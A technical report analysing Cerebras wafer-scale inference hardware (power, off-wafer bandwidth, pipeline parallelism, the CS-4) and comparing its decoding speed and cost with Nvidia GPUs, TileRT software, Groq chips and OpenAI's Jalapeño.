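A WSE-3 draws about 25 kW, though published figures range from 23 to 27 kW. The wafer runs at about 1 volt, so the current is about 25,000 amperes. Cerebras delivers this current through the face of the wafer from 84 power converters, one for each field.

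Silicon and circuit boards expand by different amounts as they warm up. Across a 21.5 cm wafer, the difference is enough to crack a conventional chip package. Cerebras therefore puts a flexible connector between the wafer and the board, and lets the copper cooling plate slide against the silicon. The cooling water has to enter at about 21 °C, while Nvidia's NVL72 racks accept water at up to 45 °C, so a Cerebras data centre needs more chillers.

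### The advertised arithmetic speed

Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops (PFLOPS), or 125 million billion operations per second, for the WSE-3 at 16 bits. Cerebras gets this number by assuming that seven out of eight weights are zero. The chip can skip multiplications by zero, and Cerebras counts the skipped operations as performed. Xie and colleagues divide by eight to get 15.6 PFLOPS for "dense" arithmetic, where the chip skips nothing. They describe dense figures as the ones developers use.

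*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that Cerebras has disclosed no dense figure, so the 15.6 PFLOPS figure assumes the 8:1 ratio is right. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* gives 25 PFLOPS dense for a newer version of the wafer that runs twice as fast, which would mean 12.5 for the WSE-3, a ratio of 10:1. The ratio was also 10:1 for the WSE-2, which Cerebras advertised at 75 PFLOPS and Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* put at 7.5.

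A rack of two CS-3s and a rack of 32 H100s have about equal 16-bit compute when dense figures are used for both. Kundu and colleagues find that the wafers have nearly eight times as much, 250 PFLOPS against 32, because they compare a sparse figure for Cerebras with a dense one for the H100s.

A single GB300, a newer GPU, performs about 15 PFLOPS at 4 bits, close to what a whole wafer performs at 16 bits, and many services now run their models at 4 bits. The wafer's advantage is that it can read its weights fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy with only one stream.

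### Little bandwidth off the wafer

All data entering or leaving a WSE-3 goes through twelve 100-gigabit Ethernet connections, which add up to 150 GB/s. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU can exchange data with neighbouring chips at 900 GB/s, and the much smaller Groq 3 can do so at about 1,200 GB/s. A WSE-3 can read its 44 GB of SRAM in 2 microseconds, but sending the same data to another machine would take about 0.3 seconds.

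The weights therefore have to stay on the wafer during inference. Cerebras says a CS-3 can handle models of up to 24 trillion parameters, but this relies on loading the weights onto the wafer layer by layer from external memory. That can work for training, where each weight serves a large batch of text. For a single stream, loading 32 GB of active weights would take 0.2 seconds per token, limiting output to about five tokens per second.

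Adding more connections to the outside of the wafer is difficult because all 84 fields have to be identical for their wires to line up across the scribe lines. High-speed connections need transmitter and receiver circuits, which take up 1 to 3 mm² each. If Cerebras added one of these circuits, it would appear in every field. Only 34 fields are on the edge of the grid, so the copies in the other 50 couldn't reach anything outside the wafer.

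Those stranded circuits would waste silicon and leave holes in the mesh that messages between cores would have to go around. The factory could in principle print a different pattern along the edge by swapping reticles partway through a wafer, but Xie and colleagues consider this too risky to be practical.

Cerebras is working with a company called Ranovus on a way to send data off the wafer without going through its edge. Cerebras wants to bond a second wafer, with optical connections, to the face of the first, so that data can leave from anywhere on the surface. It maintains that language models don't need the extra bandwidth and that the optical wafer is for scientific computing.

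### Why the wafers form a pipeline

A large model doesn't fit in one wafer's 44 GB of memory, so Cerebras has to divide it among several wafers. Tensor parallelism speeds up a single stream on GPUs, but on wafers it would add a lot of delay and save little time. A message takes about 5 microseconds to get from one CS-3 to another, so a 60-layer model with two exchanges per layer would spend about 600 microseconds per token on exchanges. Reading the weights already takes only a few microseconds per wafer.

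Bandwidth also becomes a problem when many streams run together. If a token's intermediate result is 8,192 16-bit numbers, or 16 KB, a wafer can send it in 0.1 microseconds. Sending the results for 64 streams takes 7 microseconds, which is longer than the fixed delay.

Spreading a layer's experts over several wafers has similar drawbacks. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) adds that some experts receive many more tokens than others, so some wafers would be overloaded while others waited. It concludes that pipeline parallelism, which places successive layers on successive wafers, is the only workable option.

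A pipeline suits the wafer in that the frequent, heavy traffic between cores that share a layer stays on the wafer, where the mesh can carry it. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) describes the data that crosses between wafers as mainly "activations", the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next.

### One token's path

Cerebras runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way, at up to 750 tokens per second. Cerebras (2026) outlines the path of a token, and with the usual steps of a language model filled in, it looks like this:

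1. The first wafer turns the latest token into a list of numbers.
2. It processes its first layer. The cores read the KV cache for that layer, compute attention, and multiply by the weights in their own SRAM.
3. It continues with any other layers it holds. Their weights and caches are on the same wafer, so no data has to leave.
4. A converter at the edge of the wafer turns the result into Ethernet traffic and sends it to the next wafer.
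5. Each of the other wafers does the same with its own layers.
6. The last wafer produces the new token, which returns to the first wafer as input for the next pass.

Cerebras hasn't said how many wafers Sol takes. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, Xie and colleagues estimate about 40 systems to serve 256 requests with a context window of a million tokens. Forty wafers would mean 40 hops per token, including the return to the first wafer. At 750 tokens per second, each token has 1.33 milliseconds, which would divide up roughly like this:

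| | Time per token | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hops at 5 µs | 200 µs | 15% |
| Reading all the SRAM on 40 wafers | 84 µs | 6% |
| Everything else | 1,050 µs | 79% |

The 84 microseconds is a high estimate if each layer is spread evenly over its wafer, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its weights for each token. So memory bandwidth, which limits GPUs, hardly limits this system. The hops take more than twice the 84 microseconds.

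Something else takes up most of the time. Cerebras doesn't provide a breakdown, but communication within each wafer is probably a large part of it. A message from one edge to the other has to pass through nearly a thousand cores. If each step took a nanosecond, a crossing would take about a microsecond. If each layer needed four crossings, to distribute the input and collect the sums for both attention and the experts, they would take 4 microseconds per layer, or 240 microseconds over 60 layers. Arithmetic, attention over long contexts and waiting behind other streams would account for some of the rest.

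The shares would also change if Cerebras uses a small model to draft tokens ahead. With two accepted tokens per pass, each pass could take 2.67 milliseconds at the same output speed, and the hops would take up 7.5% of that time.

### Keeping the pipeline full

With a single stream, 39 of the 40 wafers would be idle at any moment. To keep N wafers busy, the operator needs about N streams, or N small batches of streams, each at a different point in the pipeline. In the ideal case the streams don't slow each other down, so 40 streams at 750 tokens per second each would give 30,000 tokens per second in total from the same 40 wafers.

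But the streams' KV caches have to fit in the SRAM left over after the weights. Cerebras has served Llama 3 70B on four wafers. At 16 bits, the weights take up 140 GB of the wafers' 176 GB of SRAM, leaving 36 GB. The model needs about 0.33 MB of cache per token of context, so about 110,000 tokens fit in total. Four streams, the minimum to keep the pipeline busy, could have about 27,000 tokens each. Xie and colleagues found a median length of about 96,000 tokens for coding agents. Only one stream of that length would fit, so three of the four wafers would be idle at any moment.

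Newer models with compressed caches do much better. Each CS-3 also comes with a separate server with 6 TB of ordinary DRAM, where Cerebras can store caches it doesn't currently need on the wafer. That could help with agents, which often pause while a tool runs. But moving even a compressed cache back takes several milliseconds, which is too slow to do for every token.

The shortage of memory limits the context length Cerebras can offer. In May 2026 its public service supported at most 128,000 tokens, while almost half of the agent requests that Xie and colleagues collected were longer. In August, Xie and colleagues expected OpenAI to run Sol on Cerebras with a 256,000-token context instead of the full million, to save memory. Cerebras says Sol has the same context configuration on its wafers as on OpenAI's standard service.

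### Why the wafer's memory has stopped growing

A chip company would normally get more memory by moving to a newer manufacturing process with smaller transistors. This worked well for Cerebras once:

| | Process | Transistors | SRAM | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-1 | 16 nm | 1.2 trillion | 18 GB | 9 PB/s |
| WSE-2 | 7 nm | 2.6 trillion | 40 GB | 20 PB/s |
| WSE-3 | 5 nm | 4 trillion | 44 GB | 21 PB/s |

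The WSE-3 has about 50% more transistors than the WSE-2 but only 10% more SRAM. The next step looks worse, because an SRAM cell in the most common version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process is the same size as at 5 nanometres. Xie and colleagues expect no improvement at 2 nanometres either.

GPU makers can put more memory next to the processor, but Cerebras already uses nearly the largest square that fits on a standard wafer, so more SRAM would have to replace cores. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) points out that factories will keep using 30 cm wafers for the foreseeable future.

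Cerebras therefore plans to stack DRAM on top of the wafer in its CS-6, which is two generations away. The company says this would let it run a large model on a system a tenth of the size. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) interprets the plan as giving each wafer less SRAM and more arithmetic, with the DRAM making up for the lost SRAM. Bonding two whole wafers is an established process, but not when each has to work as a single chip. Xie and colleagues doubt the timetable because of the heat and mechanical stress involved.

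### CS-4: the same wafer at twice the clock speed

Cerebras (2026) announced the CS-4 on 18 August, with the first shipments due in the same quarter. It is a rack with three wafers. The company calls them WSE-3 Turbo, but they have the same design as the WSE-3 and run at twice the clock speed. Cerebras' own table compares a CS-3 with one wafer to a CS-4 with three, so most of the figures rise sixfold. For each wafer, the changes are smaller:

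| Per wafer | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 21.6 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s |
| Advertised (sparse) arithmetic | 125 PFLOPS | 250 PFLOPS |
| Bandwidth off the wafer | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| Delay between wafers | 5 µs | 2–3 µs |
| Power | about 23–27 kW | about 42–54 kW |

The power figures for CS-4 are outside estimates. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) infers about 54 kW per wafer from Cerebras' remark that the new rack delivers twice as much power to each one. Xie and colleagues estimate 125 to 135 kW for the rack, or 42 to 45 kW per wafer.

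Doubling a chip's clock speed usually more than doubles the power it uses, because the chip also needs a higher voltage. Cerebras says it kept the voltage almost the same by moving the last power converters from a circuit board to within half a millimetre of the wafer, which reduces losses between the converters and the wafer.

A faster clock shortens most of the delays in the earlier example, because it speeds up the arithmetic and the mesh as well as the memory. If the time spent on the wafers halved from 1,133 microseconds to 567, the stream would reach about 1,300 tokens per second with 5-microsecond network hops, or about 1,550 with the new 2-microsecond hops. So Cerebras needs the shorter hops to deliver the doubling in speed it advertises.

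The 2-microsecond delay requires direct links, which connect the wafers in a chain without network switches. Through switches, a hop takes about 3 microseconds. Analysts quoted in Network World's *Cerebras reimagines AI cluster design with switchless CS-4 architecture* say that direct links save equipment and power but make it harder to reroute traffic when something fails. Rerouting matters in a pipeline because the whole replica stops if a token can't get past one wafer. The I/O modules may reduce this problem because they can forward data to other wafers.

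Cerebras also claims that the CS-4 can support models with more than 50 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per weight, such a model would fill about 570 wafers. The hops between wafers, at 2 microseconds each, would add up to 1.1 milliseconds per pass, which would limit a stream to fewer than 900 passes per second even if computation took no time. Adding wafers to the pipeline makes room for a larger model but increases the time each token takes.

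The claim that the CS-4 delivers up to ten times the CS-3's throughput per watt is harder to make sense of. Doubling the speed for roughly twice the power leaves efficiency about the same, and Xie and colleagues expect at best a slight improvement from the hardware. The rest would have to come from changes in how Cerebras runs the models, such as giving some of the work to other chips.

### Leaving the prompt to GPUs

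The obvious work to give away is prefill. It depends mainly on arithmetic, so it makes poor use of the wafer. It also occupies SRAM that could serve other streams. Cerebras has announced three partnerships in which other chips read the prompt and its wafers write the answer:

| Partner | Announced | Chips for prefill | Where it will be available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | March 2026 | Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip | Amazon Bedrock |
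| AMD | July 2026 | Helios racks of AMD GPUs | Cerebras Cloud |
| Nvidia | December 2026 | GB300 NVL72 racks | Cerebras Cloud and customers' data centres |

The agreement with Nvidia was the most surprising, since Nvidia had licensed technology from Groq, Cerebras' closest rival, a year earlier. CNA's *Cerebras shares jump on Nvidia tie-up to speed up AI agents* reported it on 1 December. The first version pairs Nvidia's GB300 racks with Cerebras' CS-3s, and the plans for 2027 include pairing Vera Rubin racks with the CS-4 and its successor, the CS-5. Cerebras says that the cloud service should open before the end of 2026 and that deployments at customers' sites have begun.

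Nvidia's Dynamo software decides which machines handle each request. KVPortal, a Cerebras program that runs on the GPUs, transfers the finished KV cache to the wafers.

The wafer's narrow connections are adequate for this because the cache crosses them only once per prompt. At 70 KB per token, the compressed cache for a 96,000-token prompt is 6.7 GB. If 40 wafers each receive the cache for their own layers at 150 GB/s, the transfer takes about 1 millisecond. Llama 3 70B has a larger cache and uses only four wafers, so it would need about 50 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the time to write a long answer.

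Little public evidence so far shows how much these pairings help. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that an earlier test with AMD increased throughput per megawatt fivefold without slowing individual streams. If the gain is similar in ordinary use, it would explain much of the tenfold improvement claimed for the CS-4.

One disadvantage is that the operator has to decide how many chips of each kind to buy. Xie and colleagues point out that the best ratio shifts over the five or more years the machines are in use. Reasoning models, for instance, increased decoding, and agents that reuse stored caches then reduced prefill. A company with only GPUs can reassign them as demand changes. The design with Nvidia is partly flexible because idle GPUs can do other work, but the wafers are only good at decoding.

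Nvidia and Cerebras are also considering the arrangement Nvidia uses with Groq's chips, in which GPUs compute attention and the other chips handle the experts. This would move the KV caches off the wafers and free their SRAM for weights, but each token would have to cross between the machines twice per layer. If each crossing took 3 microseconds, a 60-layer model would spend 360 microseconds per token on crossings, more than half of the roughly 650 microseconds per token in the CS-4 example.

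## How fast do large models run on these machines, and can GPUs match them?

OpenAI released its first model on Cerebras hardware, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, in February 2026. It writes code at more than 1,000 tokens per second. According to the newsletter AI Central, it was the first model OpenAI ran in production on non-Nvidia chips. Product Hunt's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* lists a 128,000-token context and a deliberately lightweight working style. The model itself is also lightweight, so the launch showed little about how fast a large one could run.

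In May, Cerebras began serving Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In August, OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, on Cerebras' wafers. The table compares the speeds of both models on Cerebras with the fastest results on other hardware. TileRT is software for fast decoding on Nvidia GPUs, and Jalapeño is a chip OpenAI designed itself, which keeps model weights in HBM.

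| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Tokens per second, one stream | Date (2026) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | undisclosed | Cerebras | over 1,000 | February | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion (32 billion active) | Cerebras, about 20 CS-3s | 981 | May | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | undisclosed | Cerebras | up to 750 | August | OpenAI |
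| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion (all active) | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | August | Artificial Analysis, on Nvidia's machine |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | eight Nvidia B200s with TileRT | 340 to 494 | August | SemiAnalysis |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | Jalapeño | over 700 | August | OpenAI, with SemiAnalysis present |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | undisclosed | undisclosed | about 150 | mid-year | Artificial Analysis, by way of Cerebras |

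### Kimi K2.6 on about 20 wafers

The Kimi result is the best evidence that wafers can run a large model quickly, because someone other than Cerebras measured it. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Cerebras was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud service, which ran on GPUs, and 23 times as fast as the median. Those ratios imply speeds of about 146 tokens per second for the fastest GPU service and about 43 for the median.

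Cerebras stores Kimi's weights at 4 bits and does the arithmetic at 16 bits. It places all the experts for a layer on the same wafer, so sending a token to its experts doesn't use the slow connections between wafers. It also uses speculative decoding.

Some of the gap exists because most providers of open models compete on price rather than speed. The figure of 146 is the fastest speed anyone offered at the time, so it is a poor guide to how fast the hardware could run.

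Cerebras offers Kimi only to large business customers. Its director of product marketing, James Wang, told VentureBeat that traffic on a public service is unpredictable and that one user could take over the whole cluster. So no public evidence shows whether Kimi would still run at 981 tokens per second under heavy, mixed demand.

### What "up to" hides

Per-stream speed measures only the decode phase. In the Kimi test, a request with a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras. At 981 tokens per second, writing the answer takes about half a second. The model spent the other five seconds reading the prompt and generating reasoning before the answer. Moonshot's own service took 163.7 seconds for the same request.

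Speculative decoding makes speed depend on the type of text, because a small model can predict code and standard phrases more easily than unusual prose. Under Erdil's formula, a draft of five tokens yields about 3.4 tokens per pass when the large model accepts 80% of them, and 2.3 when it accepts 60%. The same machine would then run about a third slower on the harder text. The Gemma tests on LPX may show this effect, since the median speed was about 40% higher in Nvidia's own test on coding questions than in Artificial Analysis' test.

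Long contexts and heavy load also slow most machines. OpenAI writes that the best way to serve GPT-5.6 depends on prompt and output length, batch size and how often requests can reuse a stored cache. A tier advertised at "up to" a certain speed reaches that speed only when these conditions are favourable.

Some tiers also slow down by design. OpenAI's *Fast mode* describes a tier that is cheaper than Ultrafast and up to 2.5 times as fast as Standard. If a customer's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may process some requests at the standard speed and price.

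### GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), published on 13 August, announced speeds of up to 750 tokens per second for Sol, up to 14 times as fast as the Standard tier. If both maximums describe the same conditions, Standard runs at about 54 tokens per second. OpenAI opened the Ultrafast preview to selected customers and said it would widen access as capacity grew.

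A faster service could be running a smaller or more heavily compressed model. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) promises the speed "without any quality compromise" and reports no loss on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. But Cerebras ran that test itself, and its announcement doesn't say whether Sol runs with the same weights and precision on the wafers as in the standard service. The claim is still plausible, since neither faster memory nor speculative decoding lowers a model's quality.

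Cerebras also reports that Sol is 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode. These ratios imply about 68 tokens per second for Fable 5 and 150 for Opus 4.8. The comparison somewhat favors Sol, because it uses Sol's maximum speed but the speeds that Artificial Analysis reported for the Claude models.

OpenAI hasn't published Sol's size. Outside guesses put it on 70 to 100 wafers, which would hold 3.1 to 4.4 TB of weights and caches. Sol's speed is compatible with that range but doesn't confirm it. At 5 microseconds per hop, 70 to 100 hops would take 0.35 to 0.5 milliseconds of the 1.33 milliseconds available for each token, and there would be more time if the system drafts tokens ahead. The wafer count alone isn't enough to work out the number of parameters, which also depends on the precision and on how much memory OpenAI sets aside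 for caches.

MTS Live's *The Sol Also Rises* speculates that OpenAI designed Sol to fit the limited memory of Cerebras' systems. Its evidence is mainly timing, as the base model reportedly finished training in March, two months after OpenAI's deal with Cerebras. But the essay presumes that Sol shares its base model with GPT-5.5, which it says can't run on Cerebras' systems. If both claims are right, the base model's size can't be why GPT-5.5 doesn't run on them.

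### The ordinary fast tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell faster versions of their models, but these are much slower than Ultrafast. MTS Live puts Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8 at about 150 tokens per second, which matches the speed that Cerebras' comparison implies. MTS Live puts the fast setting in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at about 100 tokens per second. That figure predates OpenAI's speedup of Fast mode for Sol at the end of July.

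Customers may see lower speeds than this. Vercel, which passes requests on to many AI providers, recorded a median of 84 tokens per second in September for GPT-6 Astra, the more capable successor to Sol, in Fast mode. The first token took a median of 1.1 seconds to arrive. A stream running at 750 tokens per second would produce more than 800 tokens in that time.

These tiers all run at 80 to 150 tokens per second. Conventional GPU software reaches that range by serving fewer streams at once. So in mid-2026, a flagship model on Cerebras ran at least five times as fast as its competitors' fast tiers. It wasn't clear how much of the difference came from SRAM and how much from better software.

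### TileRT: one program instead of thousands

A GPU server has much more memory bandwidth than these speeds suggest. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) uses GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as an example. Eight B200s can read a total of 64 TB/s from memory, and generating each token requires reading about 21 GB of active weights at 4 bits. If bandwidth were the only limit, the server could generate about 3,000 tokens per second without drafting, but conventional software reaches less than a tenth of that.

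Most of the lost time goes to starting and stopping kernels, the small programs a GPU runs for each operation. Conventional serving software launches thousands of them one after another. At the end of each kernel, the GPU waits for all its parts to finish and writes the intermediate results to HBM, and the next kernel has to fetch them from there. These pauses take up most of the time when the GPU serves a single stream, but they are short compared with the useful work when it serves a large batch.

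Recording the sequence of kernels and replaying it, as Chen did in his tests, removes most of the overhead of launching them. But the kernels remain separate, so the GPU still pauses between them and loses whatever was in its fastest memory.

TileRT removes the boundaries between the kernels. Before the service starts, a compiler turns the entire decoding process into one program, which the host computer launches once and which then stays on the GPU until the answer is finished. The program works as follows:

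1. It divides each matrix multiplication into small blocks, or tiles.
2. Some groups of threads on the GPU fetch the weights for the next tile, while others multiply the current one and others exchange results with neighbouring GPUs.
3. Finished tiles go straight to the next operation through registers and on-chip cache, mostly without a trip to HBM.
4. In GLM's attention layers, one of the eight GPUs selects the earlier tokens that matter for the current one, and the other seven compute attention over them.

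Ordinary GPUs running vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, still read the prompt and then send the KV cache to the TileRT server.

This is close to what Groq does in hardware. In both cases, a compiler plans the work in advance so that the chips spend less time coordinating. Shan and colleagues make the same comparison, but note that a GPU still schedules some of its own work and reads its weights from HBM. Nvidia designed the GPU for a different style of program, and the compiler has to work around that design.

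### TileRT's speed, and what it gives up

Shan and colleagues tested TileRT with GLM-5 at 8 bits on one server with eight B200s, serving one stream at a time. They compared it with the fastest conventional results in their database, some of which used newer GPUs, 4-bit weights and multi-token prediction.

| Prompt and answer length | TileRT, 8-bit | Best conventional, 8-bit | Best conventional, 4-bit |
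|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 tokens | 494 | 136 | 256 |
| 8,000 and 1,000 tokens | 340 | 114 | 181 |

TileRT was 3 to 3.6 times as fast at the same precision. It was also 1.9 times as fast as the best 4-bit results, even though it read twice as many bytes per weight.

With 8-bit weights, the eight GPUs have enough bandwidth for about 1,500 passes per second. TileRT's best result is a third of that, or less if the software drafts tokens ahead, so further gains may be possible without new hardware.

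TileRT's speed reduces its throughput. The version that Shan and colleagues tested can serve only one request at a time on each eight-GPU server. With 8,000-token prompts, it processed 160 tokens per second per GPU, counting the tokens in the prompts. A conventional GB300 system serving 12 streams at 154 tokens per second each processed 240. TileRT therefore gave up a third of the throughput for 2.2 times the speed. That loss looks small because the GB300 system was already running at an inefficient setting. On another conventional system, Shan and colleagues found that raising the speed of each stream from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput per GPU from 5,900 tokens per second to 200, a factor of about 30.

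Kimi on Cerebras ran two to three times as fast as GLM-5 on TileRT, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. In May, Cerebras had run Kimi 6.7 times as fast as the fastest GPU service. While one token passes through a single wafer, other streams can also use the rest of the pipeline, an advantage these speeds don't measure.

The TileRT results may not carry over to agents. TileRT's speed fell by 31% when the prompt grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, with each token taking 0.9 milliseconds longer. Eight B200s should take well under a tenth of a millisecond to read the cache for the extra 7,000 tokens, so something other than bandwidth must explain most of the drop. Agents use far longer contexts, with a median prompt of 140,000 tokens in SemiAnalysis' newer benchmark of coding agents. Nearly all of that text repeats from one turn to the next, so TileRT would also need to transfer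 only the new part of the cache each time. Shan and colleagues hadn't yet tested contexts that long or partial cache transfers.

TileRT also supports very few models. Its public version runs GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and a change to a model's attention or routing can make much of the compiled plan useless. Groq's compiler has a similar weakness. These limits are a serious problem for a cloud company with dozens of models, but less so for a developer that serves a few of its own. Xiaomi and Z.ai use TileRT to run fast versions of their models on GPUs they already had. They can return those GPUs to ordinary service when demand for speed falls.

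### Is 200 tokens per second the limit for GPUs?

SemiAnalysis has also published a much lower figure for GPUs. According to Webull, the firm estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips reach roughly 100 to 200 tokens per second per user on frontier models, while Cerebras' CS-4 could reach about 4,000. The estimate appeared in August, the same month the firm published TileRT's figures of 340 and 494 on Blackwell GPUs.

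The two may be consistent. The range of 100 to 200 fits conventional software, whose best result with 8,000-token prompts was 181. The largest frontier models may also have more active parameters than GLM-5 and typically work with longer contexts, both of which slow generation. But the range understates what a GPU can do, since new software exceeded it with a 744-billion-parameter model on the same hardware.

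The 4,000 tokens per second for the CS-4 is a projection and looks high, since the doubled clock speed and shorter hops would bring Sol to only about 1,500. Reaching 4,000 would require a smaller model or much more successful drafting.

The case for SRAM is strongest for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. A dense 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB at 16 bits, and eight B200s can read that only about 460 times a second. Shan and colleagues note that Cerebras serves a dense model of this size at speeds that no eight-GPU server can reach, however good its software. Most of the largest open models are now mixtures of experts with a few tens of billions of active parameters. For those models, HBM bandwidth allows well over a thousand passes per second, and delays limit the speed instead.

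### OpenAI's Ultrafast tier on Nvidia GPUs

At the end of September 2026, SemiAnalysis posted on X that OpenAI would run Ultrafast mode for GPT-6.1 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, on Nvidia GPUs instead of Cerebras' wafers. According to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva (2026), Cerebras' shares fell nearly 20% that week, to their lowest price since the company went public in May. Restrictions on the sale of some insiders' shares also ended that week, so the post may not explain the whole fall.

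OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on X to what he called speculation about the partnership. "Cerebras is a close partner," he wrote, and said the two companies were working together on "the frontiers of speed". He didn't say which chips run GPT-6.1 Sol.

Nvidia soon confirmed a similar arrangement for a different model, GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast. On 1 October, Harris (2026) announced in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that the model runs on Blackwell GPUs, up to 8 times as fast as Astra's Standard tier. The announcement quotes two OpenAI managers, so the claim about the hardware is well supported, but the announcement doesn't mention GPT-6.1 Sol.

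*Using GPT-6*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, now lists Ultrafast for both models but doesn't name the hardware for either. Customers can choose United States or European Union processing for GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast, but only United States or global processing for Astra Ultrafast. This difference could mean that the two models run on different machines, or it could just reflect where OpenAI has spare capacity. SemiAnalysis' claim about GPT-6.1 Sol is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

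Nvidia gave Astra's speed only as a multiple. If Vercel's median of 84 tokens per second for Fast mode is 2.5 times Standard, then Standard runs at about 34 and Ultrafast at up to 270. If Astra's Standard tier is instead as fast as Sol's, Ultrafast reaches about 430. Either way, Astra would exceed the supposed limit of 200 but remain well below the 750 that OpenAI advertised for Sol on Cerebras. These estimates are rough because they combine maximum speeds with a median. Astra and Sol are also different models, and Astra may be larger.

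The number of GPUs serving each stream is also unknown. International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Climb to $237* points out that Nvidia did not disclose how many processors the service uses. OpenAI could have reached the speed through better software, many more GPUs per stream, or both.

Software probably accounts for a good part of it. OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute, Uday Ruddarraju, said in Nvidia's announcement that OpenAI used its internal models to optimise inference on the GPUs. The main obstacle to TileRT is the expert work that each new model requires, and AI systems that can write fast GPU code reduce that work. Shan and colleagues are more cautious. They find that coding agents speed up tuning within known designs, but that new designs still need expert judgement.

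OpenAI still appears to plan on using Cerebras's wafer-scale chips, judging from public information. Its deal with Cerebras for 750 megawatts of computing power runs through 2028, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

OpenAI is also developing an inference chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom. It has 15.4 TB/s of HBM bandwidth, less than Nvidia's Rubin, and its designers concentrated on removing fixed delays. To do this, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), they gave each group of cores a short path to its own section of HBM, whereas a GPU's cores reach memory by a longer, more complicated route. They also added a separate on-chip network for combining the cores' partial results.

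With a single stream and no speculative decoding, Jalapeño chips ran DeepSeek R1 at over 700 tokens per second, Kimi K2.5 at nearly 700, and GPT-OSS, a smaller open model from OpenAI, at about 1,400. Cerebras reached 981 tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, a later version of K2.5, but it used speculative decoding. If speculative decoding doubled Jalapeño's speed, as it can on other chips, Jalapeño would be faster than Cerebras's wafers on a model of about the same size.

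OpenAI's engineers also showed Codex-Spark running on Jalapeño at 1.2 milliseconds per token, or about 830 tokens per second. The same model launched on Cerebras at just over 1,000 tokens per second. This is the closest available comparison between SRAM and HBM on one model, although the two demonstrations may have used different prompts and settings.

These speeds support the argument by Davies and colleagues that machines with DRAM can serve very fast streams if their chips synchronise quickly enough. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers. SemiAnalysis watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models' answers to a set of mathematics problems were about as accurate as on Nvidia chips, but it didn't run its full set of tests. The prompts were only 8,000 tokens long, and the models were older than those in Nvidia's and AMD's latest results.

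Jalapeño also exists only as engineering samples so far. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually during 2027, with most of that year's chips arriving towards the end.

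## How many chips does one fast stream take, and what does it cost?

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a convenient model for estimating cost because its size is public and close to the largest that anyone serves openly. Its 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 GB at 4 bits each. Generating even one token requires a replica, meaning enough chips to hold all 800 GB.

### Chips for the weights alone

Xie and colleagues compare the three kinds of hardware at roughly equal cost. In round numbers, $1 million pays for one Cerebras wafer, 16 current Nvidia GPUs or 50 Groq 3 chips, including the equipment around them. Applied to V4 Pro, their comparison gives these figures:

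| | Memory per chip | Chips to hold 800 GB | Cost of those chips | Memory bandwidth per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPU | 288 GB | 3 | $0.2 million | about 130 TB/s |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 19 | $19 million | 21,000 TB/s |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB | 1,600 | $32 million | 7,500 TB/s |

Chip count alone is a poor guide to cost. A wafer has 57 times the area of an H100, so 19 wafers are a far bigger machine than 19 GPUs. The 1,600 Groq chips cost less than twice as much as the 19 wafers. Money, power and the number of streams served are better measures for comparing these systems.

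The Groq count of 1,600 chips, which would fill just over six LPX racks, is also notional. When Nvidia splits each layer of a large model between GPUs and LPUs, the LPUs hold only the experts. Somewhat fewer than 1,600 LPUs would be enough, but the operator also has to pay for the GPUs. If the LPUs generated the whole answer, they would also need room for the caches, which could more than double the count.

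Three GPUs could hold the weights, but they would have little memory left for caches and only about 24 TB/s of bandwidth. Operators instead spread a model like this over at least eight GPUs, and often over a rack of 72.

### Forty wafers for 256 streams

The 19 wafers have 836 GB of SRAM, so V4 Pro's weights nearly fill them. Xie and colleagues estimate that the model needs about 20 Cerebras systems to run with a context window of a million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. They estimate that the 40 systems would cost over $20 million and draw 1 MW of power.

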